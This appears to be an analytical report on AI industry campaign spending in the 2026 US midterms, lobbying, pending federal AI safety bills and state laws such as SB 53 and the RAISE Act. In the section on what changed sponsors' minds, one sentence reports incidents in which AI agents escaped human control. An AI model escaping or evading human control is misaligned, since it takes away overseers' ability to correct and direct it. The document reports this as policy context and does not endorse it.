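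The AI industry is less able than the carbon industry was to influence politics through both unions and companies. Construction unions often back data centres, but few workers' jobs depend on companies releasing untested models. The companies are also divided, since Anthropic and an OpenAI co-founder fund opposing sides of the argument.

### What the industry's money achieved

Most of the money went through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The Leading the Future network wants light federal rules in place of state laws, while the Public First network wants stronger safeguards. Each has one arm for Republicans and one for Democrats. Leading the Future received $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan,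 2026).

In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) analysed the records that these committees must file with the Federal Election Commission. Stan drew partly on a tracker run by the writer Molly White.

| What was counted | Amount | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| AI super PACs, on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole campaign | $79 million | Stan |
| Both networks, in primaries | $50.7 million | Sledge |
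| Both networks, for or against Alex Bores in New York's 12th district | $21.3 million | Sledge |
| Leading the Future, in the general election | About $10 million | Stan |
| Committees linked to Leading the Future, for Darline Graham in South Carolina | $4.8 million | Stan |

About 42% of the networks' primary spending therefore went to a single race. Bores, a state legislator, had co-written New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for the most powerful AI models. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, a slightly higher total than Sledge's. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher.

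The result doesn't fit well with the idea that industry money decides everything, because the side with more money lost. Nor does it suggest that voters reject AI safety, since Leading the Future defeated its target but Lasher had campaigned on AI safety too. The spending may still have been worth the money if other legislators concluded that writing a strict bill would bring $8 million of hostile advertising into their next primary.

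Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. He suggests the New York primary pushed the industry out of the public eye. White's 2026 article *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* describes how the cryptocurrency industry, which pioneered this kind of committee, backs candidates who are bound to win. Its main super PAC won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite, and 10 of 18 that were competitive. A high success rate of this kind is weak evidence of influence over voters, though backing a winner can still earn that politician's gratitude.

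The industry spent more on Graham, a Republican senator, than on any other candidate in a competitive race in November, but she lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". By then Sam Altman had said that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. Hashim expects members of Congress to fear the industry's committees less.

Lobbying continues between elections and attracts less attention than campaign spending. In one quarter of 2025, Meta spent $5.8 million on federal lobbying, Nvidia $1.9 million, Anthropic $1.01 million and OpenAI $920,000, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*. At that rate, the four companies would spend about $39 million a year, half of what the super PACs spent on the whole campaign, though Meta lobbies on much besides AI.

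Lobbyists can also help write the law. In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than the leading proposal in Congress and warned that it might prevent stronger rules later. Many voters who want "regulation" would be unable to tell the two bills apart.

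### Did voters punish the industry's friends?

On the night of the 2026 midterms, the Democrats took at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House seats, a count that later rose. They also won a Senate race in Kansas for the first time since 1932 (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). In a swing that large, Republicans of every kind lose, including those with unpopular views on AI.

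Newsweek counted 13 AI boosters among 15 defeated House Republicans but gave no figure for the survivors, so the count doesn't establish that supporting AI contributed to the defeats. If 70% of all House Republicans were boosters and AI made no difference to who lost, 13 or more of the 15 losers would still be boosters about one time in eight. The Senate figures are even weaker evidence. Newsweek gave booster scores to two of the five defeated Republican senators but reported 60%, apparently because it also counted Graham for the industry money she had received.

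A comparison among Republicans is more informative. Stan cites a *Fortune* tally of the closest races, in which most Republicans backed by either AI network lost. If voters had mainly been punishing candidates allied with the industry, Republicans backed by the safety side should have done noticeably better. The tally doesn't show margins, so the safety-backed Republicans may have lost by less.

The campaign messages are as hard to separate as the votes. Andrews's advertisements presented Graham as a puppet of Trump who cared more about his data centre than about living costs. A voter who liked the advertisements might have disliked Trump, electricity prices, data centres or all three. Larry Huynh, who advises Democrats on AI issues, told Newsweek that the election had been about costs and corruption. Even a comparison of similar districts would not separate concern about data centres from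 concern about the cost of living.

### The bills in Congress

Several members of Congress have written bills that deal with catastrophic risk directly. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared the three they considered serious. Senator Sanders and Representative Casar have proposed a fourth.

| Bill | Main sponsors | What it would do | Position on 4 December 2026 |
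|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Put independent evaluators inside the largest companies, require reports of near misses, and let the government order fixes or pause a model | Earlier version introduced in the House in July; its Republican co-author hasn't joined the new one |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Require approval before a company releases an advanced model | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December |
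| SAFE AI Act | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Put government evaluators inside companies, set binding safety standards, and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against others | Discussion draft |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders (independent), Greg Casar (Democrat) | Ban superintelligence and halt advanced development until a new regulator sets rules | Introduced in September |

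The July version of the FRONTIER Act covers disasters far smaller than human extinction. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). With that threshold, a regulator could act well before AI threatened humanity, but Hashim and colleagues note that the revised bill still sets no binding federal safety standards.

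Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would let the government's AI testing office require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep meaningful human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to start, so if Congress passed the bill in March 2027, they would begin in September 2028. The AI Futures Project expects AI that can replace the best human researchers before then.

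None of the four has become law, and all unfinished bills expire when this Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That week Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The 11 bills had enough support to leave committee, so lack of time or the leaders' choices seem to have held them up.

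New leaders could change that in January, but they will still need votes from the other party. Hashim thought the Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats. In that case they would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end debate on most bills. Democrats passed their 2022 climate law with a bare majority through a special budget procedure, but that procedure is for taxes and spending, so AI safety standards would be unlikely to qualify.

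Trump also keeps his veto, as Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. Overriding it takes a two-thirds majority in both houses. Even with 56 senators and 261 representatives, the highest totals Hashim mentioned, the Democrats would need votes from 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. Hashim thinks Trump might sign a strong bill anyway, because he hates losing and the companies are softening their opposition.

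Widespread public concern about climate change was not enough to get a cap on greenhouse-gas emissions through Congress in 2009 and 2010. The House passed a cap by 219 to 212 in June 2009. President Obama supported the bill and Democrats held close to 60 Senate seats, but Senate leaders gave up in July 2010 without a vote. Many senators, including Democrats from coal and manufacturing states, had more to fear from the bill's opponents than from its supporters.

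### What changed the sponsors' minds?

The bills have become stronger over a few months, most visibly in how they treat state laws. Their history is a rough test of whether public pressure matters.

In June, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte proposed overriding state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They narrowed the override after seven weeks of feedback. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, still objected that it would take effect at once and never expire, while the new system of outside auditors would take years to build. In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a bill that would let the government block unsafe models but would also override state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). By December, none of the three bills that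 Hashim and colleagues compared would override stronger state laws.

In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) credits voters, who she says backed candidates promising rules on AI. She has an obvious interest in that account, and most of those voters probably had other priorities. The timing partly supports her, since the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act released their outline on 19 November, about two weeks after the election, and Jacobs described it as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

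But some of the pressure came before the election. On 16 September a coalition that included Consumer Reports, the Institute for Family Studies and the Center for AI Safety's political arm wrote to Senate leaders, asking for binding standards, mandatory independent audits and protection for state laws (ARI (2026)). They cited whistleblowers' accounts and the summer's incidents, in which AI agents had escaped human control. Amodei had published his call for a slowdown four days before the letter. Incidents, insiders and organised groups seem to have introduced the stronger ideas, and the election then gave more seats to the party more willing to use them.

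Much the same happened in 2025, when the public was paying less attention. House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI laws into their budget bill. Well-funded lobbyists would be expected to win on an obscure clause in such an enormous bill. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* describes how Senator Marsha Blackburn reached a compromise with Senator Ted Cruz and abandoned it within a day. The Senate then removed the clause by 99 votes to 1. State attorneys general and Republican governors had opposed the ban because it would take away their own powers. They were also organised, and politicians found them harder to ignore than an AI company.

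### Where laws did pass

In September 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm and let the state sue them if they failed. Several polls had found majority support for the bill, but much of the industry opposed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers.

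Public opinion hadn't changed much between the two bills. SB 53, the second, was milder, and Anthropic endorsed it. Californians' support may have kept the subject alive after the veto, but industry and the governor had more say over how strict the law would be. California is still deciding how to enforce SB 53, and Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that its choices will affect policy in the rest of the country and abroad.

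New York followed a similar course. Legislators passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and in December Transformer reported that Governor Kathy Hochul had "gutted" it and was trying to turn it into something like SB 53. Trahan says that Hochul now wants to build on the law, and that Illinois has gone further than New York or California with the first American law to require annual independent safety audits of the leading AI companies. These laws apply to systems that could cause a catastrophe, so they are better evidence of a response to catastrophic risk than a zoning rule would be.

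After Congress declined to ban state AI laws, Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that threatened states with lawsuits and funding cuts, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Statement on Trump AI Executive Order* (2025). The federal government may therefore try to block an AI law even when a state's public and legislature want it.

European officials acted on AI before the public did, without pressure from a mass movement. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. Legislators later added a requirement that companies making the most powerful general-purpose models assess and reduce large-scale risks, and the act became law in 2024. The Commission had the power to propose the law, and enough parties were willing to pass it.

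The Trump administration has also begun to act without a statute. Hashim and colleagues report that its AI task force has told leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. They add that the MONITOR Act's approval system would in effect write the administration's current practice into law. The thermostatic model predicts that if companies comply, fewer people will say the government is doing too little, and demand for a law may fall. But a future president could drop the requirement without asking Congress.
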